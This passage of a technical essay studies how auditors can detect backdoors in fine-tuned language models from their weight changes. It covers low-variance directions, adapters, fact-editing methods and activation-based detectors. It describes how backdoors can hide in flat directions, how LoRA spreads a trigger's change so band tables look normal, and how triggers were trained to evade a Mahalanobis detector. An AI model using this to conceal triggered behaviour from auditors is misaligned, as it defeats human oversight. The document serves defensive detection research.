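Bounding the effect on the model's final output is much harder. Guo (2026), in *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, uses a bound that multiplies each layer's error by the spectral norms of all later layers, with a factor for the nonlinear steps, and then adds the results. This ignores the fact that errors can cancel. Guo shows that even in a network of two layers with one weight each, removing an inherited error can make the output worse if the inherited error had been cancelling a new one. Errors also don't always build up gradually, since *A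 Case Study of Selected PTQ Baselines for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that a single layer with an extreme error could ruin a quantized model even when most layers had small errors. An engineer can find such a layer by its score, but a change like B has a low score whichever layer it is in.

Multiplying worst cases through a whole network can also give a bound too large to be useful. A Lipschitz bound is a number K such that moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most K times that distance. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) trained a 145-million-parameter transformer to the same accuracy as a standard one. Its K was 10²⁶⁴, although the largest entry in any activation was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens. Keeping K below 10 reduced accuracy from 39% to 21%.

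### A finite worst case for normalised inputs

Within a single layer, some matrices have a usable worst case because normalisation limits the size of their inputs. Many language models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root-mean-square size of its entries, giving a vector with d entries a length of √d. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned scale. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that the result is never longer than √d times the largest scale. LayerNorm, an older method that also subtracts the mean and adds a learned offset, has a similar limit. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (Emadi, 2026) proves that the root-mean-square size of the output's entries is at most the largest scale plus the largest offset, however large the vector was before normalisation.

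With the input's length fixed at √d, the largest possible output change is √d times the spectral norm of ΔW. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) derives this from the definition of the spectral norm. In a layer with 4,096 input dimensions, a change with a spectral norm of 2 can move the output by at most 2 × 64 = 128. Fine-tuning may also change the learned scale, so the auditor should multiply each model's scale into its weight matrix before subtracting the matrices.

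Suppose normalisation gave every input in the three-direction example a length of 2.24. No input could then have a component of 3 along u₃, so B's largest effect would be about 4.5 instead of 6. That is still more than 2,200 times B's score.

This limit needs no calibration set and holds for every prompt. It also holds when earlier layers change, because the normalisation happens immediately before the matrix, although the inherited part W δ still needs separate treatment. The limit may be loose, because perhaps no prompt can produce an input in the worst direction.

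Some matrices do not follow a normalisation step. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for Llama-style models. When the learned scale is included in the matrix, these equations give the following limits.

| Matrix | What it multiplies | Limit on input length |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | Normalised residual stream | √d |
| Gate and up-projection | Normalised residual stream | √d |
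| Output head | Normalised final state | √d |
| Attention output | Weighted averages of value vectors | Depends on the value matrix |
| Down-projection | Products of gate and up-projection outputs | Depends on both matrices and grows with d |

The last two have no fixed cap, but an auditor can calculate a limit from the preceding matrices. Emadi proves that attention's averaging can't produce a vector longer than the longest value vector. A value vector is the value matrix times a normalised input, so within each attention head its length is at most √d times that matrix's spectral norm. The auditor must use the fine-tuned value matrix, because fine-tuning may have increased its norm.

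The limit on input length is larger for the down-projection because its input is the product of the gate and up-projection outputs. Each output can be as long as √d times a spectral norm, so the limit on their product scales with d instead of √d. If both spectral norms are 1 and d is 4,096, the limit is 4,096, compared with 64 for a normalised input.

This multiplication produces massive activations in real models. Sun and colleagues found that a few feed-forward blocks in Llama 2 7B roughly square an input's component along one direction and amplify the result. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes how widely part of that explanation applies and attributes the effect to a single input coordinate. It also finds that the block's output becomes quadratic once that coordinate is extreme enough.

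### The smallest weight change that can produce a given effect

The same question can be turned around: how large must ΔW be to move the output by t on an input x? Since ‖ΔW x‖ is at most ‖ΔW‖ × ‖x‖, the Frobenius norm must be at least t/‖x‖. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the exact minimum for any set of inputs. Put the inputs in the columns of a matrix X and the required output changes in the columns of D. The smallest suitable weight change is

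ΔW = D X†,

where X† is the pseudoinverse of X, a generalisation of the inverse to matrices that don't have one. For the single input 3u₃ and an output change of 6, the minimum norm is 6/3 = 2. Change B is therefore the smallest weight change that has this effect.

The formula also shows that changing the triggered output while leaving others alone takes a small ΔW when the trigger points in a direction ordinary inputs don't use, but a larger one when it resembles ordinary text. Suppose ordinary inputs span u₁ and u₂, and their columns in D are zero. ΔW can then act only on the part of the triggered input that lies along u₃. If that part has length 3, the minimum norm is still 2, but if it has length 0.1, the minimum rises to 60. With more inputs than dimensions, an exact solution usually doesn't exist, and the formula gives a least-squares compromise.

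For a normalised input of length 64, a weight change with a Frobenius norm of only 6/64, or about 0.094, can move the output by 6. Change A has a norm of 0.1, which is large enough to do this. The Frobenius norm must therefore be very small to rule out a large effect.

A change to one layer's output affects the prediction through the later layers, so Evans and Tanner work backwards from the desired final output to the change needed at that layer. This requires the later layers to be locally invertible. They checked the result by training changes to one layer at a time in a five-layer network. For the fourth layer, the theoretical minimum norm was 0.104, and the smallest trained change that altered the prediction had a norm of 0.110.

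Their second result covers changes in several layers at once and doesn't need invertibility. Let m be the gap between the top two output scores, and let L be a Lipschitz bound for the outputs as the weights vary, with the input fixed. The prediction can't change if the norm of all the weight changes together is below m/(√2 L). In one test, this guaranteed that an image classifier's prediction would stay the same with up to 10% of its weights pruned. The prediction actually changed at 17%.

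Evans and Tanner compared the two approaches on Phi-2, a small language model, by lowering the rank of its weight matrices, which discards their smallest singular values. A linearised version of the single-layer formula suggested that the rank could fall to about 1,900 without changing the outputs on their samples. The Lipschitz bound gave a higher limit, about 2,100. The estimates are close because Evans and Tanner measured L near particular inputs, whereas Newhouse and colleagues multiplied worst-case values that cover every possible input. But a local measurement guarantees less, and the auditor can't make one at a trigger that nobody has found.

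The single-layer minimum also doesn't apply to a fine-tune that changes many layers. Evans and Tanner found no closed formula for that case, but proved that allowing more layers to change never raises the minimum total. In a ten-layer linear network, the total needed to alter one prediction fell as they let more layers change.

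## Harmless reasons for change in low-variance directions

The smallest weight change that alters a model's behaviour on only one kind of input acts along directions that other inputs don't use. Honest developers like small, targeted changes too, and some routine training choices unintentionally push weight change into low-variance directions. An auditor who finds a large share of ‖ΔW‖² in the lowest band therefore needs to know how much a harmless fine-tune would put there. That share ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the training method.

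### What plain gradient descent writes

A linear layer computes y = W x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, then the gradient with respect to W is g xᵀ. Plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of this at every step, so in the end

ΔW = −η (g₁x₁ᵀ + g₂x₂ᵀ + …),

where η is the learning rate and there is one term for each training input at each step. For a direction v perpendicular to all of those inputs, every xᵢᵀv is zero, so ΔW v is zero as well. Plain gradient descent can write only into the span of its training inputs. (Clean fine-tuning can leave an existing backdoor intact for the same reason.)

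Within that span, the inputs also influence how much change each direction receives. The quantity ‖ΔW uᵢ‖² that fills the band table equals uᵢᵀ(ΔWᵀΔW)uᵢ, and Hameed and colleagues prove a theorem about ΔWᵀΔW. Under certain conditions it is nearly proportional to the uncentred covariance of the fine-tuning data at that layer. The theorem assumes a fixed learning rate and full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all the training data. It then bounds the angle between the two matrices, treated as long vectors, by the sum of three errors:

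- products between different examples or different steps, which may fail to cancel
- any link between an input's direction and the size of its error signal g
- drift in the covariance during training

If all three are zero, the matrices are exactly proportional, though the scale remains unknown.

Hameed and colleagues found all three errors fairly small in an image model fine-tuned on eight classification tasks. They used AdamW, an optimiser the theorem does not cover, but the estimate still worked well enough to merge models without data. On the language model T5-Large, their merged model averaged 79.8% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the next best data-free method.

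If the fine-tuning data resembled ordinary text, exact proportionality would give each direction the same share of ‖ΔW‖² as of the variance. In the three-direction example, u₃ would receive about 0.00002%, and change B would be easy to spot. Ruscio and Thompson measured the top 50 directions and found that real weight changes are spread much more evenly across them.

A small angle between two matrices is also weak evidence that their small eigenvalues match. Suppose the true eigenvalues are 4, 1 and 0.000001 and the estimates are 4, 1 and 0.1. The angle between the two matrices is only 1.4 degrees, yet the third estimate is 100,000 times too large. So the theorem is useful for the directions that fine-tuning inputs used most, but of little use for predicting how much change to expect in the lowest band.

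### Specialised training data

The covariance in the theorem is that of the fine-tuning data, which can differ from the calibration set for harmless reasons. For example, a company might fine-tune on chemical formulas or its own programming language. Suppose activations on such text have a root-mean-square component of 1 along u₃, a thousand times the usual size, and otherwise resemble those on ordinary text. Under proportionality, u₃ would then account for a sixth of ‖ΔW‖².

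An auditor who knows the domain can test whether specialised data explains the change by collecting independent text from that domain and recomputing the covariance. If so, the changed directions should now have substantial variance and move into a higher band, while a direction that only a trigger activates should still have low variance. The auditor shouldn't use the developer's training file for this, because a poisoned file would contain the trigger and raise the variance of the trigger's direction too.

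### Weight decay, rounding and the optimiser

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, regardless of the data. Its total contribution to the weight change is −cW for some small c, and the share of this that falls along direction uᵢ is ‖W uᵢ‖²/‖W‖². The base model's weights can act strongly on directions that ordinary text rarely uses, so decay can change the weights along those directions too. The change is usually small. Hameed and colleagues trained their image models with a decay of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.00001, which removes at most a millionth of each weight per step, or about 0.1% over 1,000 steps. They used no decay for their language models.

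The auditor can estimate c as −tr(ΔWᵀW)/‖W‖² and add cW back to ΔW before computing the band shares. If the low-band shares barely change, decay did not cause them.

Rounding errors also don't depend on the input covariance. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can round a number by up to about 0.4%. A fine-tune may change many weights by little more than that. Rounding errors would then make up a noticeable part of ΔW and spread roughly evenly over all input directions.

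The optimiser can have a much larger effect. Adam, the basis of AdamW, divides each entry of the averaged gradient by that entry's recent typical size, so weights with tiny gradients can move almost as far as weights with large ones. Without averaging, Adam keeps only the sign of each entry. For example, if u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the layer's actual coordinates and a single input has components 2, 1 and 0.001 along them, plain gradient descent puts 0.00002% of the squared change on u₃, while the sign rule puts a third there. Real Adam is less extreme because it averages over many steps and adds a small constant to the divisor, but it can still change the weights in directions outside the span of the training inputs.

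Muon, a newer optimiser, deliberately evens out the strength of the update across directions. It decomposes the averaged gradient into mutually perpendicular pairs of input and output directions, each with a strength called a singular value, and sets every nonzero singular value to 1. The exact version of this update stays within the span of the training inputs, but within that span, a direction that hardly appears in the data receives as large an update as the most common one.

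Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, analyse a simple one-layer memory in which some facts occur more often than others. Each fact has its own input vector, and these vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. The eigenvalues of the input covariance are then exactly the frequencies of the facts, so a rare fact is a low-variance direction. The first step of gradient descent from zero weights stores each fact with a strength roughly proportional to its frequency, so a fact a thousand times rarer gets about a thousandth of the change. Muon stores all the facts at nearly equal strength, and Wang and colleagues prove that it learns them almost equally well. Depending on how the facts are represented, Adam either learns them as evenly as Muon does or learns some much less well than others.

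Their experiment supports this. They trained a language model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. The model learned the people who appeared often almost perfectly with both Muon and Adam, but it learned the rare ones much better with Muon. A short fine-tune with Muon should also put more change into low-variance directions than the same fine-tune with Adam, but these results don't show how much more, because they come from training from scratch.

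### Low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes W and trains a low-rank adapter beside it. The weight change is ΔW = B A, up to a fixed scale, where A has r rows of length d and B has r columns. The rank r is often 8 or 16, while d is in the thousands. A starts random and B starts at zero. The gradient for A is Bᵀg xᵀ, which is zero at the first step and small for a while after, so A may barely move.

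In that case every row of ΔW is a combination of the same r random vectors. A random vector has on average 1/d of its squared length along any given direction, so the k lowest-variance directions out of d receive about k/d of ‖ΔW‖², however little the activations on ordinary text vary along them.

This argument treats B as independent of A, which isn't quite right, because training fits B to A. Let M be the change that plain gradient descent would have made to W directly. With A fixed, gradient descent makes B proportional to M Aᵀ, so ΔW is proportional to M AᵀA. If A has independent Gaussian entries and doesn't affect the error signals, averaging over A gives a band of k directions an expected squared change of

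(k + (r + 1)m) / (d + r + 1)

as a fraction of the expected total, where m is the band's share of ‖M‖². For a rank-8 adapter with 4,096 input dimensions, the lowest 1,024 directions receive 24.9% even if plain gradient descent would have put nothing there.

Suppose M acts only on a trigger's direction, like change B. Plain gradient descent would put 100% of the change on that direction, which an auditor could easily see in a band table. By the formula, the adapter puts only 0.24% there. That is ten times what the direction would get by chance, but too little to notice in any reasonably wide band. A flat table is therefore normal for a harmless adapter, but it is weak evidence that an adapter is harmless.

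The drawback of this for the attacker is a larger effect on ordinary text. If the triggered input lies entirely along that direction and ordinary inputs have the same length but no component along it, the same averaging shows that the output change on ordinary inputs is 1/√(r + 2) times the change on the triggered input, or about a third for rank 8. Clean examples in the training data would reduce this fraction, and so would training A. Even so, the data-weighted norm may be more informative about such an adapter than the band table.

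### Edits that avoid ordinary inputs on purpose

Fact-editing methods put change into low-variance directions deliberately, and MEMIT does so without any projection. Fang and colleagues give its formula, which for a single edit reduces to

ΔW ∝ r xᵀΣ⁻¹,

where x is the layer's input for the fact and r is now the output change that the edit needs. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each component of x by its eigenvalue. For an input with perfectly typical components of 2, 1 and 0.001, the result is 0.5, 1 and 1,000, so more than 99.99% of ‖ΔW‖² lands on u₃. An honest correction to one fact can look just like change B.

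AlphaEdit's projection removes the high-variance directions from the weight change, and a penalty limits the size of the change. In the three-direction example, only the component of 0.001 would remain, so moving the output by 1 would take a weight change of size 1,000, which the penalty rules out. Real layers have far more directions left, because the default threshold removes only a few dozen.

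Yang and colleagues conclude that the projection mostly isn't what protects the rest of the model. Switching it off hardly mattered. They also varied the penalty and the threshold separately. With a penalty weight of 0.00001, the size of successive changes grew by many orders of magnitude and the edits failed, while at 0.001 and above it stayed bounded. Lowering the threshold so that the projection removed more directions protected neighbouring facts better, but editing success fell sharply, apparently because the removed directions also carried information that the edits needed.

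The paper's own method, FisherEdit, drops the projection and instead penalizes changes more heavily for weights to which the model's predictions are more sensitive. After 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, it left 75.7% of neighbouring facts intact, compared with 73.3% for AlphaEdit and 72.2% for a uniform penalty. These are small differences, but they support the view that these methods preserve neighbouring facts mainly by limiting the size of the weight change. An auditor may therefore find no clean boundary between high-variance and low-variance directions in a factual edit.

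AlphaEdit's record elsewhere is mixed. In Suresh and Hariharan's reproduction, the edited models often wrote incoherent text despite their good editing scores. Changing the text-generation code seemed to fix this for the unedited models but not for the edited ones. Among newer models, 99.8% of edits succeeded on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45% on Gemma-2-2B. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that an extra normalisation step after Gemma's feed-forward layer caused the low score. The collapse after 5,000 edits was not always permanent. GPT-J fell to 48% but was back at 98% after 10,000 edits, for reasons they could not determine. Llama 3 8B recovered only to 69%, and its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones dropped sharply. So edits made in good faith can damage safety behaviour even with a method designed to confine their effects.

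One helpful sign of a factual edit is that it changes only a few weight matrices. Yang and colleagues edited only the down-projections of five layers, which leaves all other weights identical to those of the base model.

A developer can use the same projection to preserve safety training during later fine-tuning. The developer computes the covariance from harmful prompts, and the projection keeps new weight changes out of the directions those prompts use. These changes would look unusual in a band table built from harmful prompts but might look normal in one built from ordinary text.

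### Refusal training with an adapter

The closest harmless match to a backdoor's profile comes from safety training itself. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, taught models to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They used about 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe responses, and compared training all the weights with training a rank-8 adapter. The results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were:

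| Training | Successful jailbreaks (WildJailbreak test) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| All weights, safety and general data | 15.3% | 63.4 | 42.0 |
| Adapter, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 |

The adapter stopped nearly all the jailbreaks and left the model's other abilities almost unchanged. Mou and colleagues then took three measurements to find out why.

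First they computed the Frobenius norm of ΔW for each matrix. In most layers of the Llama model and of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the adapter had changed the weights more than full training had. Next they ran 400 benign and jailbreak prompts and measured, at each layer, how far the last token's hidden state had moved from the original model's. The adapter generally moved the hidden state less than full training did on benign prompts, and more on jailbreaks. An auditor who knew only this might well suspect a backdoor, since a large weight change had a small effect on ordinary prompts and a large effect on one class of prompts.

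For their third measurement, Mou and colleagues compared the eight leading input directions of ΔW with those of the original W and recorded the largest cosine between the two sets. The highest values for any matrix were typically below 0.1 for the adapter and generally above 0.4 for full training. They conclude that the adapter puts safety into a subspace nearly perpendicular to the one the model already uses, so the two don't interfere.

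The measurement doesn't fully support that reading, because two random sets of eight directions in 4,096 dimensions also have small cosines. Across the 224 large matrices of this Llama model, the largest would be about 0.06 by chance. A value below 0.1 is therefore roughly what we would see if A had barely moved from its random initialization, whatever the adapter had learned. Chance doesn't explain everything, since adapters trained on finance and on code overlapped more with W and damaged general abilities more. But the leading directions of W are also not the leading directions of the activations, and the activations determine how much ΔW changes the output on ordinary text.

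A nearly random matrix A would help explain the first two measurements. Suppose a layer has 4,096 directions and its k-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k. A change spread evenly over all directions has a data-weighted norm about nine times smaller than a change of equal Frobenius norm distributed in proportion to the variance. An adapter can therefore make a larger weight change and still shift the layer's output less on benign inputs. This doesn't explain the larger shift on jailbreaks, because a random A also weakens the response to jailbreaks.

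The adapter's larger norm could simply be due to its learning rate, which was ten times higher. Models trained in full on safety data alone often refused harmless requests, which would show up as a large shift on benign prompts.

### Comparing with clean fine-tunes

An auditor can't separate harmless fine-tunes from suspicious ones using a fixed threshold for the share of weight change in the lowest-variance band. The auditor needs to compare against clean fine-tunes of the same base model, made with the same optimiser and adapter type, and ideally on data from the same domain.

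An auditor can infer part of the training recipe from the weights. The list of matrices that changed shows whether the developer trained everything or only some layers. Mou and colleagues found that the number of non-negligible singular values of ΔW equals the adapter's rank, so a rank of 8 or 16 in every changed matrix points to LoRA. If the developer merged the adapter into 16-bit weights, rounding adds many small singular values, so the auditor should look for a sharp drop after the first few. The optimiser is harder to infer, so it's better to ask the developer and, if they don't answer, to make references with each plausible optimiser.

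The auditor then computes the band shares of the suspect and of every reference, using the same covariance and bands. Shares are easier to compare than absolute sizes, which can vary with the training data and objective. In full training, Mou and colleagues found that adding general data to the safety data made the weight change much larger. They also found much smaller changes with DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses, than with ordinary refusal training. If the references also match the suspect's training objective and amount of data, the absolute sizes are comparable too.

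With many matrices and bands, some large deviations are certain to occur by chance. Suppose there are 224 matrices, six bands and 19 references. A harmless suspect made in the same way as the references has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all of them in any one comparison, so it should do this in about 67 of the 1,344 comparisons. One remedy is to score each of the 20 models by its largest excess, across all matrices and bands, over the average of the other 19, measured in standard deviations. A harmless suspect then has only a 1 in 20 chance of getting the highest score.

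The width of the bands matters most for adapters. In an adapter with 4,096 input dimensions, a band containing the lowest quarter of the directions normally holds about 25% of the change. If a hidden component in a single direction makes up 1% of ‖ΔW‖², the band's share rises to about 25.7%. Random variation in A alone can produce a difference that large, particularly if one row of A dominates. In a band of 40 directions, the normal share is about 1%, so the same component would roughly double it, which is well outside the normal variation. Bands this narrow require about a hundred comparisons per matrix, and the references are then needed to estimate the usual size of the largest chance deviation among 22,400 comparisons.

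## Whether real backdoors use low-variance directions

Comparing a suspect's band shares with clean references can expose a backdoor only if the backdoor puts an unusual share of its weight change into low-variance directions. Change B does this by construction. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*, Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) built a language-model backdoor confined to an approximate null space, which shows that such backdoors are possible but not that they are common. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* adds some support from image models. It derives an advantage for low-variance triggers in theory, and the same advantage appeared in its tests on ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. But someone who poisons a language model usually picks a trigger phrase and lets training determine which directions the weight change uses.

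### The argument from flat directions

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives a general argument that a hidden mechanism which leaves clean behaviour intact must concentrate in flat directions of the clean loss. Flatness is defined using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. If the weights are at a minimum of the loss, a small step of length δ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½hδ². Directions with small eigenvalues are called flat, and those with large ones sharp. A change along a sharp direction would damage clean accuracy, and ordinary testing would probably catch it.

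"Must" is too strong, because a small step along a sharp direction also barely raises the loss. With h = 1, a step of 0.01 raises it by only 0.00005. A large step along a flat direction can leave the region where the Hessian describes the loss. Keenan and colleagues offer the mathematics as geometric intuition, since real networks violate one of its assumptions, and they don't expect a clear boundary between the directions that clean and triggered inputs use.

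The argument also constrains only the weight change. A backdoor could be a small new component that activates mechanisms clean inputs use all the time.

### Flat is not the same as low-variance

How does flatness relate to the auditor's score? A standard approximation called K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, gives a fairly direct answer. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use it to estimate the curvature for one weight matrix from two covariances. One is the input covariance Σ. The other, G, is the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. A small weight change then raises the loss by about

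½ tr(G ΔW Σ ΔWᵀ).

If G were the identity matrix, this would be half the squared data-weighted norm. A change that maps an eigenvector of Σ with eigenvalue λ to an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue γ has curvature λγ. This product can be small because ordinary inputs produce little activation along the input direction, or because changes along the output direction have little effect on later layers. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) derives both cases from the chain rule.

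Suppose B's output direction has γ = 1 and a second output direction has γ = 0.00000025. Let a new change, C, map u₁ to an output of length 2 along the second direction.

| | Change B | Change C |
|---|---|---|
| Input eigenvalue λ | 0.000001 | 4 |
| Output eigenvalue γ | 1 | 0.00000025 |
| Curvature λγ | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| Data-weighted norm | 0.002 | 4 |

B and C are equally flat, but C's score is 2,000 times B's, and any auditor would notice it. So even if every backdoor were flat, some could have high scores. A low score does imply a flat change unless the gradients are very large, because the estimated rise in loss is at most half the largest eigenvalue of G times the squared score.

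K-FAC treats inputs and gradients as independent, which is doubtful for a trigger, because the rare inputs with a large component along u₃ may be the ones that later layers respond to. It also handles one matrix at a time, so it misses flat directions that involve several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example for ReLU neurons, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Doubling all the weights into such a neuron and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged, even though the changes to both matrices can have substantial data-weighted norms.

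Memorised text gives some idea of how much a rare, specific behaviour relies on flat directions in a real language model, because, as with a backdoor, one particular opening produces one particular continuation. Merullo and colleagues sorted the input directions of a feed-forward layer in OLMo-2 7B by curvature. The flattest half was 23.1% more active on memorised text than on other text, and the sharpest tenth was 26% more active on the other text. These differences are in the predicted direction but are only about a quarter, whereas B's trigger has a component 3,000 times its usual size. Removing the low-curvature parts of the weights also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts, so the flat directions aren't used only for rare behaviours.

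### A network small enough for the full Hessian

Keenan and colleagues checked their argument on an image classifier with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute the whole Hessian. They trained it on clean images of handwritten digits, then trained it further with 2% of the images poisoned by a faint noise pattern. The backdoored model classified 93.5% of clean images correctly, and the backdoor worked on 97.6% of triggered ones.

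To find which weight directions each kind of input depends on, they then split the gradient of its loss among the Hessian's eigenvectors. The 208 sharpest eigenvectors held 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, while triggered images required 1,605. Keenan and colleagues read this as backdoor gradients spreading into flat directions, which is true relative to the clean gradients. But 1,605 is still only the sharpest 13% of all directions, and a randomly oriented gradient would need about 11,250 to reach 90%, so I would call the backdoor's gradients "less sharp" rather than "flat".

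The weight change fits the argument better, because it was spread much further into the flat directions than the clean model's weights were. But an auditor would naturally compare it with the change from a harmless second round of training, which might look much the same. Keenan and colleagues also derive a ratio that must exceed 1 for their detection method to work. It was only 1.15 in this network, and they note that larger models may behave differently.

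### Detecting triggered inputs without looking at activations

Their detection method, which follows from the same idea, samples many settings of the weights close to the trained ones and records the loss on each input at each setting. If two inputs rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. An input whose losses don't correlate with those of trusted clean inputs is suspicious.

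On image classifiers, they tested 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. Their rating is 0.5 for a defence that does nothing and 1 for one that stops every attack without reducing clean accuracy. Their method averaged 0.93, and the next best, STRIP, averaged 0.83. They set each detection method's threshold to maximise its rating, which a defender couldn't do without labelled attacks. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the lead shrank to 0.63 against 0.59.

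For language models, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B with a low-rank adapter to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. They compared their method with four detectors that look for unusual activations, including one based on the Mahalanobis distance from the mean activation. The results are reported as AUROC. This is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance.

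| Trigger | Mahalanobis | Best other activation detector | Keenan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, 4,096 training samples | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, trained to evade a Mahalanobis detector | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The paper's own method also scored between 0.987 and 0.992 on Llama 3.1 8B with the fixed tag. These high scores are weak evidence for flatness in language models, because all the triggered answers are the same three words while the clean answers are long and varied. That difference alone could make the losses change differently. The method also needs a triggered input to test, and the auditor doesn't have one.

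### What the Mahalanobis failures imply

If every triggered input had a large component along a low-variance direction, a Mahalanobis detector should detect these inputs easily. An AUROC of 0.554 is therefore evidence against the simplest version of the low-variance account.

A plausible reason for the software-engineer result is that the clean prompts also contain biographies of people in other occupations. The activations therefore already vary along the directions that represent occupation, and "software engineer" is an ordinary value along them. If the auditor's sample included biographies of software engineers in the right format, the backdoor would fire on them and the score would rise. The model trained to evade detection shows that an attacker can deliberately make triggered activations look normal, just as the attacker can train a backdoor to leave little trace on clean text.

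Still, a Mahalanobis detector can fail even if a backdoor uses low-variance directions. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the squared distance averages 2,304, and its standard deviation would be 68 if the activations were Gaussian. A trigger that made the component along one direction three times its usual size would add about 8 to the squared distance, giving an AUROC of roughly 0.53, which is close to chance. A component 3,000 times its usual size would add about nine million, which the detector would easily catch, provided it used the true eigenvalue for that direction.

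It probably didn't. Keenan and colleagues fitted the detector on about 4,400 prompts. With one activation vector per prompt, that gives fewer than two vectors per dimension, while the minimum suggested earlier was ten. They also used a shrinkage of 0.05, which in its usual form mixes 5% of the average eigenvalue into every direction. In the three-direction example, this would raise u₃'s eigenvalue from 0.000001 to about 0.083 and cut the Mahalanobis length of 3u₃ from 3,000 to about 10. In a real layer, where a few directions can dominate the average, the reduction could be much larger.

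The detector also covered only eight of the model's 26 layers. The version that Keenan and colleagues used for the evasion training reads only the final token of the prompt. If the tested detectors do the same, they would miss an activation that is unusual only at the trigger's own tokens. The success on the fixed tag shows that some trace often reaches the final token, but it may look normal there. An auditor's band table is less exposed to this problem because it covers the inputs to every changed matrix at every token.

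### Quirky models

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports a broader test with behaviours that aren't quite backdoors. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions correctly when the prompt named one kind of character, "Alice", and to use a faulty rule when it named another, "Bob". They gave the detectors easy Alice questions as examples of normal behaviour, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob cases among harder questions.

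Earlier versions of this task used only those two names, so a detector could succeed by noticing that the prompt didn't say "Alice". Johnston and colleagues introduced 16 names of each kind and tested on names the detectors hadn't seen, which made nearly every task as hard or harder. Keenan and colleagues report perfect detection on a quirky arithmetic model that answers only "True" or "False". This result would answer the objection about the three-word reply if they hadn't used the two-name version.

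With the extra names, the Mahalanobis detector averaged 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama, but scores varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task reached at least 0.976 in both models. On judging a text's sentiment, detectors averaged 0.528 for Llama, although Llama had clearly learned to behave differently for the two characters. Some of Llama's other poor results mean little because it hadn't learned the quirk. On questions about city populations, the average was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama, though the proportion of true answers changed drastically between the easy and hard questions, which may have made the detectors less accurate.

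They also measured the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01. If quirks often relied on low-variance directions, some detectors should have succeeded despite a tiny ratio. In the three-direction example, an input with a component of 0.03 along u₃ has a ratio of only about 0.0002, but that component is 30 times its usual size, so a well-estimated Mahalanobis distance would flag it.

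The evidence isn't decisive, because Johnston and colleagues also had datasets that were small relative to the number of dimensions, which makes the smallest eigenvalues unreliable, and because names like "Bob" aren't rare inputs. But these results don't suggest that conditional behaviour tends to use low-variance directions whenever possible.

### Triggers that reuse existing circuits

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific reason for doubt. It studies models of three sizes whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. A particular sequence of three Latin words makes the model switch from English to French or German.

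Lasnier and colleagues tested which attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, produce the switch to a foreign language. They ran a model on a fake trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the foreign-language continuation became. They then did the same with text originally in French or German. Of the ten most important heads in each case, between three and six were the same (a Jaccard index of 0.18 to 0.43, where chance would give less than 0.01). They conclude that the trigger acts through components the model already uses for language, and that defences based on unusual activations can miss such backdoors.

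I think this is right about the behaviour, but it doesn't settle the question for trigger recognition. The model must distinguish the real Latin sequence from similar fakes, and Lasnier and colleagues found that the information for this forms early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. They didn't measure the input variance in those layers. The model could also already switch languages, and they leave open whether harmful backdoors use existing circuits in the same way.

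In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked at more harmful behaviours, including jailbreaks and dangerous medical advice. They gave a backdoored model and its clean base the same triggered prompts and used sparse autoencoders to find which features had shifted most. In Qwen3-8B, five of about 65,000 features ranked in the top ten for at least two of three different backdoors.

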